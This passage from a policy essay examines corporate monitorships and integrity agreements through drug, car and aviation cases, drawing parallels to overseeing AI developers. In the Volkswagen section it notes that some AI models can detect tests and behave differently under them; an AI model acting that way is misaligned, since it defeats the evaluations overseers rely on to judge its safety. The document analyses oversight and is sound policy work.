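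Bloom replies that a careful work plan prevents much of this, and that a monitor can save a company money in the long run by helping it avoid another offence. The caps and budgets should help too. But a budget set for one weak department may be far too small if the monitor finds the problem throughout the company, so prosecutors need to be willing to raise it.

Monitors may also go easy on a company because they want more work. The two-year ban stops the monitor from taking a job with the same company, but companies in future cases choose whom to nominate and may avoid anyone known for being tough. Repeat appointments are common enough for this to matter. Three of the five monitors the Fraud Section appointed in 2022 had already monitored another company on its list.

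Officials can answer that they reject weak candidates, so a monitor who wants more work also has to impress prosecutors. They can also say that experience is useful, and the department's criteria include past work as a monitor. Both answers are fair, but letting officials draw up the list of candidates would address the conflict more directly. The implant cases show the risk of that approach, so a committee, rather than one prosecutor, would have to choose.

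A third complaint is that monitors pay too much attention to paperwork. They can easily count how many employees completed a training course, but it is much harder to tell whether one of them would challenge a manager who wanted to hide a failed test. Morford acknowledged the problem in 2008, warning that a well-designed programme does not reduce reoffending if the company fails to put it into practice. Bloom recommends surprise tests and watching closely whether senior managers follow the rules themselves. These are good methods, but the public can rarely check how thoroughly a particular monitor used them.

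Secrecy is a serious problem in monitorships. The Fraud Section did not publish a list of its active monitors until April 2020, after years of criticism, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Now Publishing Names of Active Compliance Monitors* (2020). Outsiders still seldom learn what a monitor found, which recommendations the company rejected or why prosecutors released the company from oversight. There are strong reasons to protect trade secrets and keep interviews frank, but they do not justify withholding everything. A monitor could publish a summary of the main recommendations and how many the company had adopted, without naming employees or describing weaknesses that the company had yet to fix.

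## The record in pharmaceuticals

Since the early 2000s, many of the largest drug companies have paid to settle federal cases, promised reforms and accepted outside reviewers. Prosecutors later caught some of them again. Most of the cases were about how a company sold its drugs, and a few were about whether it made and tested them properly. A settlement can make a sales force more careful without making any drug safer, so improvements in sales practices and in drug safety need separate evidence.

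### Corporate integrity agreements

Drug companies usually sign a corporate integrity agreement, a contract with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and seldom get a monitor of the kind the Justice Department appoints. The company accepts about five years of obligations, and in exchange the inspector general agrees not to exclude it from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes, as HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* explains. Those programmes do not pay for an excluded company's products, so exclusion would cost a drug company much of its American sales.

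The company must appoint a compliance officer, train its staff, run a confidential reporting line and hire an outside reviewer, often an accounting or consulting firm. The company chooses the reviewer, but the inspector general can reject the choice. An official in the inspector general's office reads the company's reports and sometimes visits. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2018) counted 652 new agreements with health companies and practitioners of all kinds between July 2005 and July 2017. Officials had made visits for 155 of these agreements, usually lasting a day or a day and a half.

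Penalties for breaking an agreement were small. The inspector general demanded them 41 times in those twelve years, and the median demand was $18,000. Drug makers signed only about 6 per cent of the agreements but accounted for $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion in related settlements, so a penalty of that size would be negligible for most of them.

### Why large companies need not fear exclusion

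Over the same period, the inspector general excluded four parties, none of them drug makers, for breaking their agreements: a medical equipment supplier, a chain of clinics, a practice management company and a medical group.

The most likely reason is that excluding a large drug company would hurt the patients who take its drugs. Medicare would stop paying for any of its medicines, including patented ones with no good substitute. Both the company and the government know this, so the threat of exclusion is hard to believe.

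The law also makes exclusion compulsory after a conviction for a crime related to a federal health programme, which gives prosecutors a reason to choose carefully whom they convict. When Pfizer settled in 2009, the guilty plea came from a subsidiary several layers below the parent company. CNN's *Feds Found Pfizer Too Big to Nail* (2010) reported that this subsidiary was a shell that had never sold a drug. The government could therefore exclude it without affecting patients or Pfizer.

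Excluding an executive is more realistic than excluding a company, because no patient loses a medicine. HHS excluded three former Purdue executives for 12 years. An appeals court upheld its power to exclude them but told it to justify the length of the exclusions, according to Pink Sheet's *Purdue Execs' Exclusion Stands But Court Tells HHS To Justify 12-Year Term*. In June 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg was still warning executives, in *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements*, that exclusion could end their careers if they neglected a corporate integrity agreement.

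### Purdue Pharma's first settlement

Purdue made OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. In May 2007 its affiliate Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to a felony because sales representatives had fraudulently marketed OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Purdue Feels the Pain of OxyContin Felony, Fine* (2007) put the cost at more than $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible officers, the kind of liability upheld in *Park*. Purdue Pharma was not convicted. It signed an integrity agreement and continued to sell OxyContin.

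HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Purdue set out exactly what the outside reviewer had to check. Each year the reviewer drew two samples:

- The first was 75 questions that doctors had put to Purdue's medical department after dealing with a sales representative. Sixty concerned sensitive subjects such as addiction, abuse and unapproved uses, and Purdue's compliance officer had already marked 40 of those as suspicious. The reviewer checked whether the records were complete and what Purdue had done about the suspicious ones.
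- The second was 50 forms on which Purdue's district managers described sales visits they had watched. Managers had to spend at least five days a year with each representative. The reviewer checked that the forms were complete and that the compliance officer had followed up any improper statement.

In the second and fourth years the reviewer also examined Purdue's policies, including those on bonuses, promotional material and the funding of events.

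These were sensible checks for the offence Purdue had just admitted. If a representative told a doctor that OxyContin was hardly addictive, a manager might hear it, or the doctor's follow-up question might reveal it. But representatives knew when their manager was in the room, and the reviewer saw only what the manager chose to write down.

### What the reviewers were not asked to check

In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three conspiracies. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), the first ran from about May 2007, the month Purdue signed the integrity agreement, to about March 2017.

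Diversion is the leakage of prescription opioids to people with no medical need for them. To detect it, Purdue had since 2002 required its sales representatives to report signs that a doctor was prescribing improperly, such as long queues, patients who had travelled a long way or very short appointments. Senior employees reviewed the reports and put some prescribers on a list called Region Zero. Representatives were supposed to stop visiting the prescribers on that list.

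Purdue admitted that it failed to give the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) full information about more than a hundred prescribers it had been warned about, and that it kept sending representatives to prescribers it had good reason to drop. It also gave the DEA sales figures to support its requests to manufacture more opioids, without disclosing that Region Zero prescribers had written over 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

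The integrity agreement did not require the reviewer to look at any of this. Purdue had to tell the inspector general about probable violations of health-programme law and of the rules on labelling and promotion, but that duty did not cover the DEA's rules on diversion. A reviewer could have checked all 125 records without error every year and never learned that Region Zero existed.

One case became public long before the plea. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Questions surround pharma company's response to drug ring*, Purdue had prescribing data on a Los Angeles clinic and warnings about it from pharmacists and its own representatives, but did not report the clinic to the DEA until 2011, two months after the authorities had shut it down. The integrity agreement was in force at the time. Purdue's general counsel replied that the company had complied with the law and that passing on every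 unconfirmed claim would have been irresponsible.

The second conspiracy was closer to what the reviewer examined. From about June 2009, Purdue agreed to pay two healthcare providers speaking fees and other sums, partly to get them to prescribe more of its opioids. The integrity agreement required policies on such payments, and the reviewer's occasional policy checks covered promotional events. But neither annual sample included payments to doctors, so the reviewer could have approved a good policy without seeing that Purdue was breaking it.

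The third began after the agreement had expired. In 2016, partly to sell more opioids, Purdue paid Practice Fusion, a medical-records company, $959,700 for a package that included on-screen prompts for doctors to assess patients' pain.

It is hard to tell whether the reviewers noticed any warning signs, because Purdue sent their findings to the government in annual reports that HHS mostly refused to release. In 2011 the campaign group Public Citizen sued for these reports and Pfizer's, and both companies joined the case to oppose their release. A district court ruled at least partly in the group's favour two years later, after Purdue's agreement had ended.

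### What changed at Purdue

The 2020 plea did not include an allegation that Purdue had again told doctors OxyContin was less addictive, so the integrity agreement may have improved what sales representatives said. This evidence is weak because a plea covers only what the two sides agree to include, and several states accused Purdue of continuing to mislead doctors.

Purdue Pharma stopped using sales representatives to promote opioids in February 2018. In 2020 it said it was following a voluntary injunction restricting its promotion and had agreed to an independent monitor. These changes were bigger than anything in the 2007 agreement, but that agreement had ended years before. The many lawsuits Purdue faced by 2018 and its bankruptcy by 2020 explain the changes much better than the agreement does.

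Purdue made the main change to the drug itself in 2010, when it introduced an OxyContin pill that was harder to crush and inject. The integrity agreement had not required this. Many users switched to heroin, so the new pill did not make opioid users as a whole safer. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

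### The end of the company

On 28 April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed the sentence that Purdue and prosecutors had agreed to in 2020. The fine was $3.544 billion and the forfeiture $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. Purdue's criminal history added two of the nine points in its culpability score, which raised the bottom of the guideline range from $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion. The agreed fine was just below that higher minimum.

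The extra points made almost no practical difference, because Purdue could not pay. The Justice Department will never collect much of the total, and will receive $225 million if the bankruptcy plan works as intended (KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026)). The plan gives priority to creditors, mainly state and local governments. It is part of a wider $7.4 billion settlement, which was able to go ahead after a sentencing that included nearly seven hours of testimony from people affected by the epidemic (Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026)).

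The plea agreement ruled out probation. It also let Purdue withdraw its plea before sentencing if the inspector general moved to exclude the company's successor from federal health programmes, so even a second set of convictions did not make exclusion likely.

Arleo accepted the deal as the best choice she had, but she was plainly unhappy with it. "Your government failed you," she told the victims, according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026). Purdue announced that it would close permanently on 1 May and transfer nearly all its assets to a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose proceeds are meant to pay for treating and preventing opioid addiction. Under that plan, Purdue was no longer an operating business by late 2026. Its owners lost the company 19 years after the first guilty plea, and this was the most complete reform in Purdue's history.

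### Pfizer in 2004 and 2009

In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a Pfizer subsidiary, pleaded guilty to promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses, including pain and bipolar disorder. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but its manufacturer may not market it for them. The settlement cost $430 million, and Pfizer signed a five-year integrity agreement.

In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion over similar promotion of four other drugs. The criminal part concerned Bextra, a painkiller that Pfizer had marketed for uses and doses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve because of safety concerns. Pfizer then signed another integrity agreement. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the company had already signed three, and that the $2.3 billion was reportedly less than three weeks of its sales.

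Pfizer could fairly blame the Neurontin offence partly on Warner-Lambert, which had begun the promotion before Pfizer bought it in 2000. It could not blame Warner-Lambert for everything in the 2009 case, in which the government alleged that Pfizer had continued to promote some of the drugs illegally into 2007 and 2008, while the 2004 agreement was in force and outside reviewers were checking its marketing.

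Whistleblowers, including a former Pfizer sales representative, told the government about the promotion, as is typical in the industry. GAO found that 31 of the 37 agreements with drug makers it studied followed whistleblower lawsuits, in which an insider sues on the government's behalf and can keep a share of the money recovered. Reviewers working from a company's own records seem to have been much worse at finding new offences.

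Stopping a company's illegal marketing may not undo its effects. *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use in the Case of Neurontin* (Kesselheim et al., 2011) found that doctors were not deterred from prescribing the drug for unapproved purposes. Years of promotion had already formed their habits, and cheap generic versions arrived in 2004, the year of the settlement.

Pfizer has not had another settlement on the scale of 2009 for its own off-label marketing. The integrity agreement it signed that year may have worked, but such cases also became harder to bring against anyone after 2012, when a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Caronia* that the government could not prosecute a salesman merely for truthful speech about unapproved uses. In 2018, Pfizer paid nearly $24 million over allegations that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' copays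 for its drugs, and signed another integrity agreement. Pfizer had withdrawn Bextra in 2005 at the FDA's request, so the drug was no longer a danger to patients by the time of the 2009 settlement.

### GlaxoSmithKline in 2012

*Corporate practices and health* records that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) pleaded guilty in 2012 to unlawful promotion and to withholding safety data, and paid $3 billion, a larger settlement than Pfizer's. GSK had promoted two antidepressants for unapproved uses, Paxil for treating children and Wellbutrin for purposes such as weight loss. It had also withheld from the FDA some safety data about Avandia, a diabetes drug. GSK had signed an integrity agreement in 2003, but that agreement followed a dispute over the prices it charged Medicaid.

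The 2012 agreement went further than most because it changed how GSK paid its staff. The company could not base its American representatives' bonuses on individual sales, and executives involved in serious misconduct could forfeit up to three years of performance pay. The government soon used similar terms with Par Pharmaceutical, which accepted limits on sales incentives and a comparable forfeiture rule when it pleaded guilty to off-label marketing, according to Citeline's *Par's Off-Label Plea Deal Includes Clawback For Execs' Pay*.

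This is the clearest change in sales practice in any of these cases, although GSK had begun changing its American bonuses in 2011, before the plea. It was already negotiating with prosecutors by then, so the case may have been the cause. GSK later extended the policy to other countries. In 2019, two years after the integrity agreement ended, it brought back individual sales incentives for some representatives, including in the United States. New managers and competition for staff with companies that paid sales bonuses may also have contributed, but the timing suggests that the reform depended heavily on the agreement.

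The agreement also did little to prevent misconduct outside its scope. In 2014 a Chinese court fined GSK about $490 million because its staff had bribed doctors and hospitals to increase sales. Some of the bribery had continued after the American settlement.

The agreement required GSK to be more open about its research, which could help doctors and regulators identify dangerous drugs sooner. It cannot be credited with reducing the use of Avandia, because the FDA had already severely restricted the drug in 2010 over evidence about heart attacks. The FDA relaxed those limits in 2013 after reviewing the data further.

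### Ranbaxy's false test results

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, is the closest parallel among these companies to an AI developer that falsifies a safety test. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million in all. It admitted selling substandard drugs made at two Indian factories and lying to the FDA about stability tests, which show whether a medicine keeps its strength and purity over time. Workers ran some tests on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have run them months apart, and Ranbaxy reported false dates.

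A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had exposed the fraud. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008, and in 2012 the company accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The decree required Ranbaxy to hire outside experts to audit its data and inspect its factories. The company could not sell the affected factories' drugs in the United States until the FDA was satisfied.

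The misconduct continued. In 2013 the FDA blocked drugs from a third factory, at Mohali, over poor manufacturing practices. Early in 2014, after the guilty plea and two years into the decree, it blocked drugs from a fourth, at Toansa. Government inspectors there found that staff had repeated failed tests until they got an acceptable result and then left out the failures.

Even so, Ranbaxy's case did more for product safety than the others, because the FDA could keep suspect drugs from American patients while the company tried to improve. The agency did not need to prove another crime or risk destroying the company. The FDA cleared the Mohali factory in 2017, but by then a rival, Sun Pharmaceutical, had bought Ranbaxy. The improvement may owe as much to the new owner as to the outside experts.

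### Evidence from the whole industry

These companies are not exceptional. *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities*, a 2020 study by Denis Arnold, Oscar Jerome Stewart and Tammy Beck in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, added up the penalties imposed on 26 large drug companies from 2003 to 2016 for illegal activities such as overcharging, off-label marketing and kickbacks. Twenty-two of the companies paid at least one penalty, and the total was about $33 billion. Eleven companies accounted for 88 per cent of it. GSK paid by far the most, almost $10 billion, or roughly 1.5 per cent of its revenue over the period.

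The study shows that penalties were common and usually small relative to revenue, but it was not designed to test whether settlements work. A penalty often comes years after the offence, so a company that has already reformed may still be paying for old misconduct. An increase in penalties may also only mean that prosecutors are working harder. Reoffending rates in other industries are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

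American penalties are already large by international standards, though larger ones might deter more. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* calculates that the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion through whistleblower suits between January 2009 and September 2012, equal to 0.8 per cent of US prescription drug sales. Industry bodies elsewhere imposed charges for breaches of their own promotion codes equal to about 0.014 per cent of sales in Sweden and 0.005 per cent in the UK, where many companies also reoffended. Even 0.8 per cent of sales is modest for a company that expects illegal promotion to create a bestselling drug.

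Little research has examined whether any of this changes behaviour. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* found few evaluations of how well different ways of regulating drug promotion work. No published study appears to have compared prescribing at companies with and without integrity agreements in a way that isolates the agreements' effect. Such a comparison would be difficult because a company often signs an agreement around the time its drug is losing its patent, attracting lawsuits or receiving new safety warnings, any of which could reduce sales. Researchers would also need the reviewers' reports, most of which are still confidential.

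## The record in car making and aviation

In the drug cases, prosecutors mostly pursued illegal selling, whereas the cases against Boeing and the car industry began with products that killed people, injured them or polluted the air. Prosecutors still nearly always charged the company with deceiving regulators or customers, which is easier to prove than a crime of unsafe design. As a result, most monitors examined how the company reported problems, and few examined how it designed or built its products.

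| Company | Fault in the product | Crime | Settlement | Outside overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Accelerators could stick or catch on floor mats | Wire fraud | DPA in 2014, $1.2 billion | Monitor |
| General Motors | Ignition switches could cut the engine and airbags | Concealing a defect from the regulator; wire fraud | DPA in 2015, $900 million | Monitor |
| Takata | Airbag inflators could explode | Wire fraud | Guilty plea in 2017, $1 billion | Monitor |
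| Volkswagen | Diesel cars cheated in emissions tests | Conspiracy, obstruction and false import statements | Guilty plea in 2017, $2.8 billion | Monitor |
| Boeing | Flight-control software could force the nose down | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | DPA in 2021, $2.5 billion; NPA in 2025, $1.1 billion | None at first, then a consultant |
| Cruise | A driverless car dragged a pedestrian | Giving a regulator a false record | DPA in 2024, $500,000 | None |

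### Toyota's accelerators

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed a family of four. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled some models and assured the public that it had dealt with the cause, although it knew that other models had the same problem and that some pedals could stick without a floor mat trapping them. It cancelled a planned change to the pedals to avoid alerting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

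Toyota admitted misleading consumers and NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. The Associated Press (2014) reported that William Pauley, the judge who accepted the agreement, called the case a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct" and urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible. No Toyota executive is publicly known to have been charged.

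The monitor was David Kelley, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Toyota (2014) said he would review how the company communicated about safety, shared information about accidents internally, and prepared and shared certain technical reports. He did not have to judge whether Toyota's cars were safe. Toyota said it had already improved its quality control and added four weeks to the development of each new vehicle.

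Kelley's three-year term ended in August 2017, and Pauley dismissed the charge that October, according to The Japan Times (2017). Kelley declined to discuss his work, citing confidentiality.

Toyota has had no comparable scandal over accelerators since, but its own safety fixes are a more likely reason than the monitor. It had already begun recalling millions of cars and installing software that lets the brake override the accelerator before the monitor arrived.

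Toyota's record on honest reporting is worse. In 2021 it agreed to pay $180 million for filing emissions defect reports late or failing to file them between 2005 and late 2015. The failures continued for more than a year after the DPA, though these reports were due to a different regulator. Hino, Toyota's truck-making subsidiary, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2025 to a fraud involving false emissions data. In Japan, another subsidiary, Daihatsu, admitted in 2023 that it had rigged safety tests for decades, and Toyota admitted the next year to improper certification tests on seven models. Most of this was outside Kelley's remit, but it suggests that his work did not change the wider group much.

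### General Motors' ignition switches

A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn the ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power-assisted brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time it settled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

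Some GM employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company did not tell NHTSA until February 2014. The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* was for concealing the defect from the regulator, and the second was for wire fraud against customers, some of whom had bought used cars that GM had certified as safe. Prosecutors could not charge GM with selling a dangerous car, because American vehicle-safety law makes it a crime to mislead the regulator about a deadly defect but not to sell a car that has one. Federal law also does not make it a crime to sell a dangerous AI model.

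The monitor, Bart Schwartz, reviewed GM's public statements about safety, how its engineers shared data, and how it decided on recalls. This scope was useful because different departments had each held part of the evidence about the switch for years. His reports are not public. A judge dismissed the case in September 2018.

GM became much more willing to recall cars. It recalled about 30 million worldwide in 2014 alone, dismissed 15 employees and set up a programme for staff to report hazards. But it did all this before Schwartz started, while it faced congressional hearings and a criminal investigation. A better test came between 2016 and 2019, when GM repeatedly asked NHTSA to excuse it from recalling about six million trucks and SUVs with Takata airbags. NHTSA refused in 2020, and GM recalled them. GM resisted an expensive recall, but it did so openly and gave the regulator its evidence.

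### Takata's false test results

Takata made airbag inflators that burned ammonium nitrate to produce gas. Years of heat and humidity could damage the chemical, making it burn so violently that it burst its metal container and sprayed fragments at the driver or passenger. The inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Takata admitted giving carmakers false test results for about fifteen years to persuade them to buy the inflators.

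Of the $1 billion, $850 million went to carmakers and $125 million to injured people as compensation. Takata's fine was only $25 million. The company filed for bankruptcy four months after pleading guilty, and a rival bought most of its business in 2018. Prosecutors also charged three executives, but none has stood trial in the United States.

In a 2015 settlement with NHTSA, Takata had already agreed to phase out the most dangerous type of inflator and accept a monitor, John Buretta. He also oversaw the recalls, which involved 19 carmakers and tens of millions of cars.

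Buretta published reports, which is unusual for a monitor. He examined how carmakers tried to reach owners and recommended phone calls, text messages and home visits as well as letters. By December 2018, carmakers had replaced about two-thirds of the 50 million inflators then under recall, including more than seven million that year, leaving about 16.7 million. Nobody can say how many replacements were due to Buretta's advice, but outsiders could at least see whether the work was getting done. His task also suited a monitor because replaced inflators are easy to count and each replacement makes a car safer.

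### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the difference in 2014 by testing cars on roads. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for more than a year.

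In the Volkswagen case, prosecutors came closest to charging the design itself. One count was a conspiracy that included violating the Clean Air Act, which prohibits the kind of cheating software Volkswagen used. The case is also a warning about testing AI models, since some can tell when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

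Larry Thompson, a former deputy US attorney general, served as monitor under Volkswagen's guilty plea and as independent auditor under a civil settlement. The settlement required Volkswagen to separate the staff who certified engines from those who developed them, and to have an outside company test its cars on the road. These reforms were well chosen because they would make the same fraud much harder to commit and much easier to detect.

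The auditor's annual reports were public. In the 2018 report, the first, Thompson objected to Volkswagen withholding some information as privileged. In September 2020 he certified that the company's compliance programme was designed to prevent and detect similar offences.

No similar fraud in newer Volkswagen cars has come to light in the United States, but the company stopped selling diesel cars there after the scandal, so it has had little opportunity to repeat it. The clearest public health benefit came from another part of the civil settlements, which made Volkswagen buy back or repair most of the polluting cars.

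### Cruise's crash report

The case against Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by GM, is the closest precedent for prosecuting an AI developer. An AI system Cruise had built injured someone, federal rules required the company to file a report, and prosecutors charged it over what the report left out.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that it dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour.

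#### What Cruise knew

Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the company's leaders spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. a director posted in the internal channel for the crash that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

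Cruise's representatives planned to show officials a video of the crash and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from clearly seeing the dragging, which nobody from Cruise mentioned. NHTSA received the full video the same day. But Cruise's written report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, and both it and a second report left out the dragging. Cruise did not correct the record until 3 November.

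Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. An internal investigation can save prosecutors months of work, but they shouldn't rely on it to decide what the company's employees intended.

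#### The criminal and civil settlements

The DPA was to last three years and required Cruise to pay the fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors explained in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) that Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and shared some privileged documents. The employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

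Cruise had already accepted closer supervision in a civil settlement two months earlier. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it paid $1.5 million and had to report every 90 days for two years on four subjects:

- how many cars it was running in each zip code, how far they had driven and whether a safety driver was on board
- software updates likely to affect how the cars drove
- traffic violations, including ones for which the police had not issued a ticket
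- the benchmarks it used to judge safety, including any that would require it to cut back its operations

Cruise also had to meet officials every quarter, with GM attending. NHTSA could demand reports and meetings every 60 days, and could extend the order by up to a year. The regulator would have learned far more about how the cars drove from these terms than from an annual report on a compliance programme. Their weakness was that Cruise supplied the figures and the order did not appoint anyone outside the company to check them.

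#### What happened to the company

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted before either settlement. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permit because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had to stop commercial driverless operations in the state until it showed it had corrected the problems. The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to ABC News' *NHTSA*.

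Cruise never recovered. Its founder resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff (ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*). It later resumed testing with safety drivers and paid a further $112,500 to California's utilities commission (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In December 2024, less than a month after the DPA, GM announced that it would stop funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles*, 2024). GM then cut almost half of Cruise's remaining workforce, and Cruise's chief executive left (Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*).

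The DPA was therefore never properly tested, because Cruise soon had no taxi service whose crashes or reports anyone could study. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $1 billion a year that GM expected to save by restructuring the business. The suspension did far more damage, but an AI developer has no similar permit to lose, so a settlement as mild as Cruise's would put much less pressure on it.

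GM's own monitorship, which had ended five years before the crash, also concerned honest reporting to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise operated largely independently of GM, which may be why Cruise did not pick up whatever GM had learned from it.

### Boeing's first agreement

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading activated it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Neither crew could regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

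In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, not with a crime over this design. They alleged that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to MCAS, which led the agency to leave the software out of its pilot training requirements. Prosecutors filed a three-year DPA on the same day as the charge. The $2.5 billion consisted of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million. A jury later acquitted one of the two employees, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

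The department decided against a monitor and had Boeing report on its own progress instead. It reasoned that only a few employees had committed the offence, that senior managers had not helped them, and that Boeing had improved its compliance programme. This judgement was generous given Boeing's record. In February 2021, a month after the agreement, the FAA announced that Boeing would pay $6.6 million, mostly because it had missed targets in a 2015 settlement that required it to improve its compliance with safety rules.

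The FAA had meanwhile kept the 737 MAX out of service for 20 months. It let the plane fly again only after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and it required pilots to train in a simulator. These changes were in place before the DPA, and MCAS has not caused another crash.

### The door plug and the finding of breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the DPA's term was due to end, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but more than a dozen lawsuits over passengers' physical and emotional injuries were before a Washington state court in 2026 (Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*). Boeing's factory workers had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets. When they put it back, they left out the four bolts that held it in place.

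The Justice Department told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing disagreed. The blowout had put Boeing's conduct under intense scrutiny, but the department did not give the bolts as its reason.

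That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second penalty of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December. He objected that the department's diversity policy would influence the choice of monitor and that the court would have too little say over the monitor's appointment and work.

The rejection led to a milder settlement for Boeing. In May 2025, less than a month before the scheduled trial, the department signed an NPA with the company and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) puts the cost at $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and quality. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. A consultant chosen by the company can do good work but has less reason to press managers who resist. Prosecutors also lose the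 control over selection that they have with a monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He doubted that the deal did enough to protect people who fly, but judges have little power to refuse when prosecutors ask to drop a case, and he found no bad faith by the prosecutors.

### The families' challenges

Many of the victims' families wanted a trial. Their difficulties began in February 2020, when the Justice Department incorrectly told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication.

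Federal law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors. The department had charged Boeing with deceiving FAA officials, so it did not consider the families victims of the crime and had not consulted them about the DPA. O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that the people who died in the crashes were victims too, because the fraud had led directly to their deaths. A few months later he found that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families, but concluded he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

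The Fifth Circuit told the families in December 2023 that their challenge was premature. By the time it considered the matter again, Boeing had breached the DPA. A three-judge panel held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, that the breach had ended the agreement, leaving nothing to challenge. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a lawyer for the families complains that the court rejected their challenge first as too early and then as too late.

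The families also argued that prosecutors had misled them about the NPA during a video call in May 2025. The judges disagreed, and confirmed that the department could charge Boeing again if the company broke the new agreement. They held that the victims' rights law gave them no power to consider whether dropping the case was in the public interest.

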